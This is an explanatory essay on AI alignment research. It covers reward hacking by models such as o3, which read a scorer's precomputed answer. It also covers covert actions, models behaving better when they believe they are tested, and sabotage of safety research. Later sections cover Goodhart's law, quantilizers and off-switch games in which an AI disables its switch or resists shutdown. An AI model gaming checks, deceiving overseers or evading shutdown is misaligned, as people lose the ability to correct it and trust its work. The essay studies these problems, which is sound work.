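METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in June 2025 that some models had gamed its tests. OpenAI's o3 did so in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of research-engineering tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the main reason for the gap was that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. In one of these tasks, which was to make a program faster, o3 searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scorer had already calculated,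 and returned it. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user had intended, and it answered no each time.

Unlike the robot arm that flipped the Lego block, which had no representation of what its designers meant, o3 had information about what the user wanted and could state it. Its answers don't prove that this information played any part in its decision to cheat, because it may have worked this out only when asked. Still, o3 cheated despite being able to identify the intended goal, so that ability doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue the goal.

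*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* adapted several such tests for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. o3 gamed the tests by far the most, often after being told not to. Claude 3.7 gamed them more than its predecessor, Claude 3.5, or its successor, Opus 4. All these models could presumably explain what cheating is, so the differences probably come from training. The researchers used a language model as the judge and found that results varied with details of the set-up, so the ranking is more reliable than any exact rate.

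The way developers train models to reason seems to be part of the cause. In a separate set of tests, reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised the rate at which models exploited their specifications. Countermeasures applied while the models were in use lowered the rate, but not to zero. These tests are weaker evidence than METR's on this question, because a model may exploit a flaw without recognising that the user would object.

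### How narrow training changes what a model pursues

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class.

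One explanation is that a language model has learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that training shifts it from one to another. Bayes' rule roughly describes this shift. Suppose the odds start at a million to one in favour of a helpful character over a malicious one, and the malicious character is twice as likely to supply insecure code without a warning. Twenty examples of such code multiply the odds of the malicious character by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the two about equally likely. If the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the examples don't change the odds, which accounts for the security-class result.

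Researchers at OpenAI found more direct support later in 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and could strengthen or weaken the harmful behaviour by adjusting it. A few hundred examples of good behaviour undid the damage. That seems too few to have taught the model ethics again from scratch, so the harmful training had probably left its knowledge of good behaviour intact and changed which character it acted out.

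Anthropic researchers reported a related result the same year. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of these wider effects, though it still cheated. As with the insecure code, the context in which the model learned a behaviour strongly influenced what else it learned.

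### When written principles carry over

If narrow training can select a bad character, broader training might select a good one, and considerable evidence suggests that it can. In 2024, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a method in which they trained models on the text of OpenAI's safety rules and on examples of reasoning about how the rules apply. The examples were in plain English, but the improvement carried over to requests in other languages and requests disguised in code.

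In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. They taught o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, a short list of principles against deception, then tested them in 26 kinds of situation that differed from the training. o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

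A thirtyfold reduction in covert actions in unfamiliar situations is strong evidence that training can affect behaviour beyond the examples it covers. It also supports Barnett's expectation that good behaviour generalises, and suggests that designers can use a concept the model already has by describing it in words. At the remaining rate of 0.4%, a model would still take about 4,000 covert actions in a million situations like those in the tests.

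The trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When Schoen and colleagues altered these remarks, the rate of covert action changed, so some of the improvement came from the models' belief that they were being watched. A model that has adopted the principles and one that follows them only when watched behave alike in every test they recognise as a test. To tell them apart, researchers need tests that the models mistake for real work, or a way to detect the difference in the models' internal activity.

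## How much harm can a small error in the objective do?

Suppose an AI pursues exactly the objective its designers gave it, but the objective is slightly wrong. If the objective scores every available option within 1 unit of its true value, the AI can lose at most 2 units by choosing the option that scores highest. That option's score may be 1 unit too high and the best option's score 1 unit too low, but if the best option were more than 2 units better, it would still score higher and the AI would choose it.

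An objective that is nearly right on average can still lead an AI to choose a worthless plan. Suppose there are a million plans, none worth more than 10 units, and the objective scores all of them correctly except a worthless one, which it overrates by 100 units. The objective's average error is only 0.0001 units, but an AI that maximizes it will always pick the worthless plan.

### Goodhart's law

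The AI finds the worthless plan because it searches for high scores, and an error can produce a high score as easily as real value can. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the law's wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and many of the key ideas to earlier work by Donald Campbell and Charles Goodhart.

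David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four versions of the law in 2018. Suppose an AI chooses restaurants for Alice by their online ratings:

- In the regressional version, ratings contain random error, so the top-rated restaurant is probably good but also lucky.
- In the extremal version, ratings track quality among ordinary restaurants, but most of the perfect scores belong to places with only two reviews.
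- In the causal version, good food raises ratings, but raising a rating by pestering happy customers for reviews doesn't improve the food.
- In the adversarial version, a restaurant learns how the AI chooses and buys fake reviews.

### Values the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an objective that omits some of what people care about. In the model, the world has several attributes and people are better off with more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the AI keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

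Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero, optimisation might proceed like this:

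| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score on the objective | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system is useful at first, because it corrects a shortage of revenue and engagement. But its score keeps rising after the real value has peaked, and it ends up doing more harm than good.

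Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could give up a little more of that attribute and gain something it is scored on. They also show that the loss has no limit under two conditions. The first is that pushing any attribute far enough leads to something impossible or undesirable, as it does when each extra unit adds less value and takes more resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. The result holds for any optimisation method.

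In this example, getting the weights wrong does much less harm than leaving attributes out. If the designers had included all four attributes but given revenue and engagement double weight, the system would have settled at about 6.3 units of each of those and 3.2 of each of the others. The real value would have been 19.0, or 95% of the best possible. Leaving out diversity and well-being reduces the real value to 71% of the best possible.

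The model's assumptions are strong. A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS called the paper's assumption that more of every attribute is always better unjustified. *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) also records a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings. In practice, an omitted attribute may be safer if the objective depends on it. For example, a recommender that ruins its community may lose the users who bring in its revenue, in which case maximizing revenue would favor keeping well-being above the minimum.

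Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the AI to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If it can do this, any improvement in its score can be a real improvement. But in the example, the system starts with all its resources in use, so requiring this would stop the AI from doing anything. The second remedy is for people to revise the objective as the AI works. If the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene, people can guarantee steady improvement by naming whichever attributes matter most at the time. This requires the AI not to interfere with their revisions.

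### The optimiser's curse

An objective that includes everything people value can still contain random errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that choosing the option with the highest estimated value leads to disappointment on average, even when the estimates are correct on average. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it and chooses that option will be disappointed by an average of 0.85.

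The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. When they are 1 unit apart, it averages 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 2 units apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.21 and the success rate rises to 92%. The original paper reported an average disappointment of only 0.22 for options 1 unit apart because of an error in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

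The remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If true values average zero and both they and the errors are normally distributed, then

expected true value = score × (prior variance) / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose there are 1,000 options, each scored by its true value plus an error, and the true values and errors both have a variance of 1. The best-looking option scores about 4.6 on average. A Bayesian with the correct prior halves this and expects 2.3, which is right on average. A Bayesian who believes that true values have a variance of 9 multiplies the score by 0.9 and expects 4.1, which is 1.8 too high on average.

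| Number of options | Average top score | Average true value of that option | Expected with a prior variance of 9 | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 |

A Bayesian with the wrong prior again overestimates the value of the option it chooses, and this bias grows as options are added. The true value of the chosen option also rises. A Bayesian with the correct prior would choose the same option, because all the estimates are equally noisy and neither prior changes their order. The overconfident Bayesian does worse only when the decision depends on how much value it expects. If carrying out the best plan means giving up 3 units of value, the correct Bayesian doesn't act, while the overconfident one does and loses 0.7 units on average.

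Errors of unequal size can change which option looks best. In the discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, one reader describes ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine have very unreliable labels, ranging from 36 to 60. The box marked 60 looks best, but each of those nine holds 45 coins. Someone who allows for the noise in the labels takes the box marked 50.

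An AI might notice that its prior is wrong. If it believes that true values have a variance of 9 and errors a variance of 1, it should expect the scores to have a variance of 10, but the 1,000 scores it has been given have a variance of about 2. Hierarchical Bayesian models can estimate the prior from the scores. Smith and Winkler used such models, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

But an AI can learn only the total variance from the scores. A variance of 1.8 for true values and 0.2 for errors also adds up to 2, so it predicts the same scores as the correct split. An AI that believed in this split would again multiply the top score by 0.9 and expect 4.1. To find its mistake, it would have to learn what some of the options were worth, or score them again with fresh errors.

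### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* wondered where the correct prior would come from. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, raises the same difficulty for an AI that is uncertain about what people value, and withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning removes the regressional version of Goodhart's law. Bayesian estimates are right on average if the prior is objectively correct, and many of the weaker guarantees still require the truth to be among the hypotheses. If the truth is not among them, Bayesian updating can lead to certainty in a wrong answer, as in the example of Alice's lunches.

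Demski also doubts that averaging many imperfect objectives produces one that is safe to optimise, since the average is also imperfect. Suppose an AI gives equal probability to ten utility functions, one of which is correct. A cautious plan is worth 5 under all ten. A bolder plan is worth 10 under the nine incorrect functions and −30 under the correct one. The bolder plan averages 6, so the AI chooses it. A wider prior would not fix this, because the prior already includes the correct function and the other nine outweigh it.

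Stuart Armstrong, whose claims about Goodhart's law prompted the essay, replied that this depends on how steeply people's real utility falls when they lose something essential. If the bolder plan is worth −100 under the correct function, its average is −1 and the AI rejects it. So designers can protect fragile values by telling the AI that such losses are severe, but only if they know this in advance and the AI predicts that the plan will cause such a loss.

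Manheim argued that a mixture of objectives can help when the candidates have something in common. Most ways of making people satisfied with their lives also involve some pleasure, so an AI unsure which of the two matters may look for outcomes that provide both. Demski answered that uncertainty doesn't always encourage compromise. For example, an AI might think its goal is equally likely to be paperclips or staples, and have enough metal to make 100 of either or 45 objects that count as both. It expects 50 units from making only paperclips and 45 from the compromise, so it will gamble on one hypothesis and ignore the other.

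He did expect candidate objectives that fit the same evidence about people to agree a good deal, which would make it harder for an outcome to score well on most of them but very badly on the correct one. He thought this would help but not quite be enough. That seems right, because the two hypotheses about smiling faces also agreed on every training image.

The *AISC team report*, on limiting how hard an AI optimises, gives a more favourable answer for an ideal case. An agent whose beliefs captured all the available information about its goals would already have allowed for any overestimate it could detect from that information, so maximising expected utility would be the best it could do. The report gives reasons to doubt that a real agent could have such beliefs. Computing them is hard, and even unlimited computation would leave the problem of choosing the prior. That choice matters because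 the actions that score best usually lie far from the designers' data, where the agent has to rely on its prior about how reliable the proxy is.

### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far developers could optimise a language model against a learned reward model before the results got worse. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human judgments would have been too expensive. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised against the proxies, and checked the results with the larger model.

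They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The real reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and starting models, measures how far the answers have moved. The constant α describes the initial benefit of optimising, and β describes how quickly errors overtake it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the real reward in the first curve peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than unselected ones.

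Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise sooner than a smaller one, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

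Random error of the kind Smith and Winkler studied can't explain the decline, because with normally distributed errors a higher score always means a higher expected true value, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal version of Goodhart's law. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

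The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model didn't improve the trade-off, because it had the same effect on the real reward as stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They calculated that collecting fresh feedback and retraining the proxy should help, with a benefit that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But they treated the large model's judgments as correct throughout, so they didn't measure the further loss when human raters approve answers they shouldn't.

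*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results with about half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

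*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a slight error can cause severe misalignment if the objective rewards both a goal and a step towards it. Suppose Alice values a long trip at 100 units, and after each trip she needs 1,000 days to save for the next. An AI's objective correctly gives 100 units for each trip, but also gives 5 units for every day she has the money for one. Spending the money as soon as she has enough earns about 0.1 units per day, while keeping it forever earns 5 units per day, so an AI maximizing this objective would never have her travel. This error is easy to make because having the money is a good sign that a trip is coming.

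### Why the size of rare errors matters

Whether hard optimisation is disappointing or disastrous depends partly on how common very large errors in the objective are. In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues studied models that are penalised for moving away from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence. They proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while barely moving from its starting point and producing no more real value than before.

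For example, suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds M is 1/M². An error above 100 million would then occur once in 10¹⁶ answers. A model that learns to give such an answer once in 10,000 times raises its average score by at least 10,000, but its KL divergence is only about 0.003, so the penalty barely increases. A person reading a few hundred answers probably wouldn't notice the change.

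With normally distributed errors, the same strategy gains little. An error of 100 standard deviations is so improbable that producing one just once every 10,000 answers adds about 0.5 to the KL divergence, and it raises the average score by only 0.01. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the real value, relaxing the penalty increases the real value. They tested several reward models and found results consistent with light tails, so the worst case did not seem to apply to those models. They warned that other sources of reward might behave differently.

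Heavy-tailed errors also make a high score weaker evidence of a high true value. If true values and errors are both standard normal, a score of 10 implies an expected true value of 5. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), a score of 10 implies about 0.4, and a score of 100 only about 0.04. A Bayesian who knew this would ignore the highest scores. One who wrongly assumed normal errors would expect a true value of 50 from a score of 100 and, on average, get almost nothing.

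### Is value really so fragile?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2009 that a future without detailed guidance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, is not convinced that small errors would do so much harm. She points out that the usual examples leave out an entire value, such as consciousness or variety, as a person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system that has seen many faces makes subtler mistakes, and the faces it generates look much more like faces than anything people could produce from a written description.

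The recommender supports her distinction between distorting a value and omitting it. But Gao and colleagues' proxies had also learned their objective from examples, and optimising them hard still made the answers worse. A learned objective may be nearly right in ordinary cases and badly wrong in the cases a search finds. Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis gives more reason to expect AIs to share human concepts, raised the related problem that two outcomes that seem similar to people may be far apart in an AI's representation of the world, and vice versa. It therefore isn't clear what "a small error" should mean.

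Grace's other argument is that a slightly wrong objective is disastrous mainly if one AI takes over suddenly and keeps that objective forever. The world already contains companies, political movements and individuals whose aims differ from the general good, and laws and social pressure keep most of them in check. If people can go on correcting AI systems, the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than the systems gain influence. She considers this an empirical question and doesn't think the answer is obviously bad.

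Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks the dispute confuses two issues. Fragility is how sensitive the future is to a change in the objective, which depends on what kind of system pursues the objective and who can intervene. Someone who imagines a single AI maximising one function forever may call values fragile, while someone who expects the same error in the objective but imagines many limited systems under supervision may disagree.

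In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, stopping the recommender at the right moment gives a real value of 20 instead of 14, which makes Grace's reply precise. But to stop it then, people have to notice the decline in real value while the score is still rising. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues add in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that an AI has an incentive to hide a fault in its objective if it knows its designers will repair it, because its present goals are less likely to be achieved if the designers replace them.

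### Searching less hard

Turner proposes that we avoid building an AI whose goal is to get a high score from an evaluator. He compares two children. One wants to work hard and behave well, and the other wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. They act alike while they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, he finds more ways to earn a high rating without working, whereas the first has no reason to look for them.

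Turner argues that even simple goals, such as making diamonds, become dangerous if a very capable AI searches all possible plans for the one an evaluator rates highest. The evaluator would have to withstand every deception the search could find. He concludes that much of the difficulty comes from this design rather than the complexity of human values. A person choosing among three research projects also misjudges some of them, but the errors are modest because the person isn't searching every conceivable project for the one with the highest estimate.

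This is a good objection to treating unlimited search as the ideal. But it relies on designers getting an AI to care about the thing itself, which nobody can yet do reliably. Turner also accepts that no decision-maker entirely escapes the optimiser's curse, and that such an AI could go wrong in other ways.

Another approach, which Taylor and colleagues call mild optimisation, is to limit the search directly, so that the system pursues its goal "without trying too hard". The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a precise version. It starts with a base distribution, such as the plans people would ordinarily write, ranks those plans by its objective, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No plan is more than 1/q times as likely to be picked as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm from picking a plan at random from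 the base distribution.

The protection costs some of the benefit. Suppose true values and errors are both standard normal, as before, and one ordinary plan in a million would cause a catastrophe that the objective doesn't detect:

| Fraction chosen from | Average true value | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 1 in 1,000 |

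Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% gains half a unit and raises the maximum risk tenfold. Demski likes this tradeoff because designers who are more confident in their objective can safely choose a smaller fraction. In the worst case, the risk also builds up over repeated decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, an AI that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

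The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe. Turner asks where designers would find one that contains enough good plans, and whether any suitable fraction exists if the base consists of all possible plans. Plans that people might have written are probably the safest choice, but they limit what the AI can achieve. If the chance of a person writing down a cure for a disease is less than one in a billion, a quantilizer that picks from the top 0.1% of plans has at most a one in a million chance of proposing it.

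## Can an AI stay safe by remaining uncertain about human values?

A quantilizer limits the harm from a wrong objective by searching less hard. Stuart Russell, who worked with Ng on the first IRL algorithms, proposes a different safeguard in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that an AI should aim only to give people what they want, start out unsure what that is, and learn it from what they do. Such an AI has a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction, because people have information it needs. Critics doubt that it would still have this reason once it had learned a lot about what people want.

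### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already given the idea a mathematical form, now usually known as an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both players know its prior. The robot doesn't take over the human's desires. If it sees Alice make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself.

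Alice and the robot share a reward, so she has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 units and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04 units, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as if nobody were watching, so it doesn't account for actions chosen to inform the robot.

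The definition of the game takes as given the prior and the human model, which caused so much trouble for IRL. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still follows the convention that both players know the prior, and the robot can work out what an action reveals about θ only by assuming a particular human policy.

### A written reward as evidence

People can also tell a robot what they want by writing a reward function, and they may get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. They assume that

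P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how good the resulting behaviour would be, by the intended reward, in the environment the designer had in mind. As before, β measures how reliable the person is.

Suppose Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross dirt and grass to reach a target, and she doesn't think of lava. The robot considers that a square of lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10. Her map had no lava, so she was equally likely to write the same reward function whichever value is right, and the robot learns nothing about lava from it. If the robot started out thinking the three values were equally probable, lava is still worth 0 on average, and a robot that maximised expected reward would drive across it to save a few steps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot judge each square by the worst reward it considered plausible, which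 sends it around the lava.

They tested this in a simulated grid world. The designer considered a map that was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test map was 5% lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while one that treated the reward as evidence mostly avoided the lava. Treating the reward as evidence still worked when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 noisy measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had to reason from the labels instead of the measurements, so it was harder to work out which rewards fitted the designer's intended behaviour and how uncertain to be about them.

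Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method needs a prior that includes something close to the intended reward, and it assumes designers' errors are random rather than biased. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the robot's uncertainty to be more useful for deciding when to consult the designer than for making the robot cautious.

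### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the simplest version of this question. An AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the switch.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to Alice with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

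0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If Alice knows whether the action is good and never makes a mistake, she allows it only when it is worth +10, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The AI defers even though its only objective is to maximize Alice's reward and it has no rule requiring obedience.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a faultless person | Defer to someone who errs 5% of the time |
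|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never does worse by letting a perfectly rational person decide whether to switch it off, and that it does better whenever it is unsure whether its planned action is good or bad. It benefits because it learns about the action from the person's decision. If the switch went off at random, the AI would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to leave it working.

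The last column shows how little human error it takes to change the result. If p is the probability that the action is good and e is the person's error rate, deferring beats acting by

20 × (1 − p) × (1 − e) − 10 × p × e

The first term is the harm the person prevents, and the second is the benefit lost when the person wrongly stops a good action. With e at 5%, the total is negative when p exceeds about 97.4%.

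Above that point, the AI wouldn't want to stop even after Alice pressed the switch. At p = 99%, a press lowers its estimate that the action is good only to 84%, because it considers a mistaken press more probable than a bad action. It then values carrying on at about 5 units and stopping at 0. A second press would persuade it to stop, but only if it thought she made her mistakes independently. If it thought she feared the action for a bad reason, it could attribute any number of presses to that fear.

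Sometimes the AI should overrule the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool that shouldn't let the child switch it off. But high stakes favour deferring. If the bad outcome were worth −2,000, the AI would defer to someone with a 5% error rate until it was about 99.97% sure it was right.

Designers might try to keep the AI deferring by making it less confident than its evidence warrants. In the example, too little confidence seems to do much less harm than too much. An AI that defers when the action has a 99% chance of being good loses 0.3 units. An AI that is 99% confident when the real chance is 60% acts alone and gets −2, when deferring would have given 5.3. But the AI also needs to know enough to propose something worthwhile, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the AI has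 more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that an AI without uncertainty will disable its off switch if the person isn't fully rational.

### When the AI and the person know different things

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI that has obtained some code to delete files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system. Only the AI knows which, and only the person knows which system the computer has. All four combinations are equally probable:

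| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and refuse it on the old one, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The person does better if the AI bypasses the off switch by running old code without asking, and waits only when it has new code. The average payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

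Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and need never defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often rather than more. So can letting them exchange a limited amount of information. The model covers a single decision and assumes that asking the person doesn't reduce the payoff. It also assumes that the two share exactly the same payoffs, so the results don't cover an AI with a wrong idea of what the person wants.

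### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's main objection is that an AI loses its reason to defer as it learns. Suppose it believes that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. Making the right product is worth 100 units and making the wrong one is worth nothing, so guessing is worth 50 on average. If people switch the AI off, they will pursue what they want less efficiently and get 60. Being switched off is therefore better than guessing, but worse than making the right product once the AI has learned which one people want.

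But the AI could also prevent the shutdown, find out which product people want, and then make it. If finding out reduces the value by 1 unit, this option is worth 99. People can offer the AI information, but it gets more value by extracting that information and keeping control. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

If people do want one of those products, they get nearly everything they hoped for. If they want neither, the AI still expects 99 units, but they get a world full of office supplies. When they rush to the switch, the AI treats this as evidence of which product they prefer, because its hypotheses include no other explanation.

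An AI can stop learning about human values while it is still uncertain about them, once more evidence isn't worth collecting. From then on, it maximises the average of its remaining hypotheses, as if its designers had given it that average as a fixed objective. Any error in its prior or its model of humans is then permanent unless people can override the AI. An AI that foresees reaching this point has a reason to avoid being switched off even before then.

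Designers can't keep an AI safe by making it believe that human behaviour will never resolve its doubts about human values. Pressing the off switch is human behaviour too, so the AI would have no reason to respond to it.

Scott Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), which presents Yudkowsky's objection and Russell's replies, distinguishes two ways to succeed. Designers can build an AI so good that nobody needs to stop it, or one that people can stop and repair if it goes wrong. An AI that has correctly learned what people want is the first kind, and its refusal to shut down may be no worse than a parent's refusal to obey a furious toddler. Yudkowsky objects that uncertainty about values doesn't produce the second kind, which people need if their attempt at the first fails.

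### Errors that an off switch should catch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyzes what happens when programmers make a mistake in the reward function itself. In its main example, a safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and the two values of θ are equally probable. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the AI believe the risky action is worth +54 when θ is 1.

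The faulty AI may learn θ perfectly from the person's instructions and still take the risky action, which looks better than the safe one whatever θ is. With the best possible instructions, the expected result is about

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

An off switch changes nothing if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it, because the AI compares a value of 0 for stopping with an apparent value of 54 for carrying on. If programmers instead force the AI to stop on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys. A working AI then produces a value of 1 and a faulty one produces 0, for an average of 0.9.

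That solution fails if the AI can find a route to its goal that avoids the switch. Carey considers rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown, but a large reward also makes a working AI shut down for no reason. A more careful version gives the AI exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI slightly worse off, but not if it brings a small benefit, for instance because the AI can use the switch's parts for something else.

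Testing the AI's model of people may not expose the error either. Under one proposal, the AI follows instructions for a while, then acts independently only if it predicted those instructions accurately. Carey imagines an AI that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and represents both as "a". Whenever the person chooses the good action, the AI's prediction of "a" counts as correct, but once the AI starts acting independently, it performs the bad action every time.

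These examples are artificial, and a sign error that survives testing may be rare. But an off switch is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being right. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in an AI with no incentive to remove it. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game AI shuts down when a vigilant person would ask it to. Two of these conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the AI knows what the person has observed.

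### Does a sound prior solve the problem?

Russell told Alexander that the paperclip example rests on a misunderstanding of the proposal. He said an AI could be certain that people want either paperclips or staples only if its designers had given everything else a prior probability of zero. A sensible AI would start with a weak prior and narrow it gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission. Continuing to observe is also an action, so the AI should ask about that too if it might do harm. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem with it.

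A theorem supports the first part of this reply. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues show in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) that if the true theory is among the hypotheses, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if δ is 5% and the true theory starts at 1%, there is at most a 5% chance that it ever drops below 0.05%. This is because when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't rise on average, and a positive quantity with that property has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

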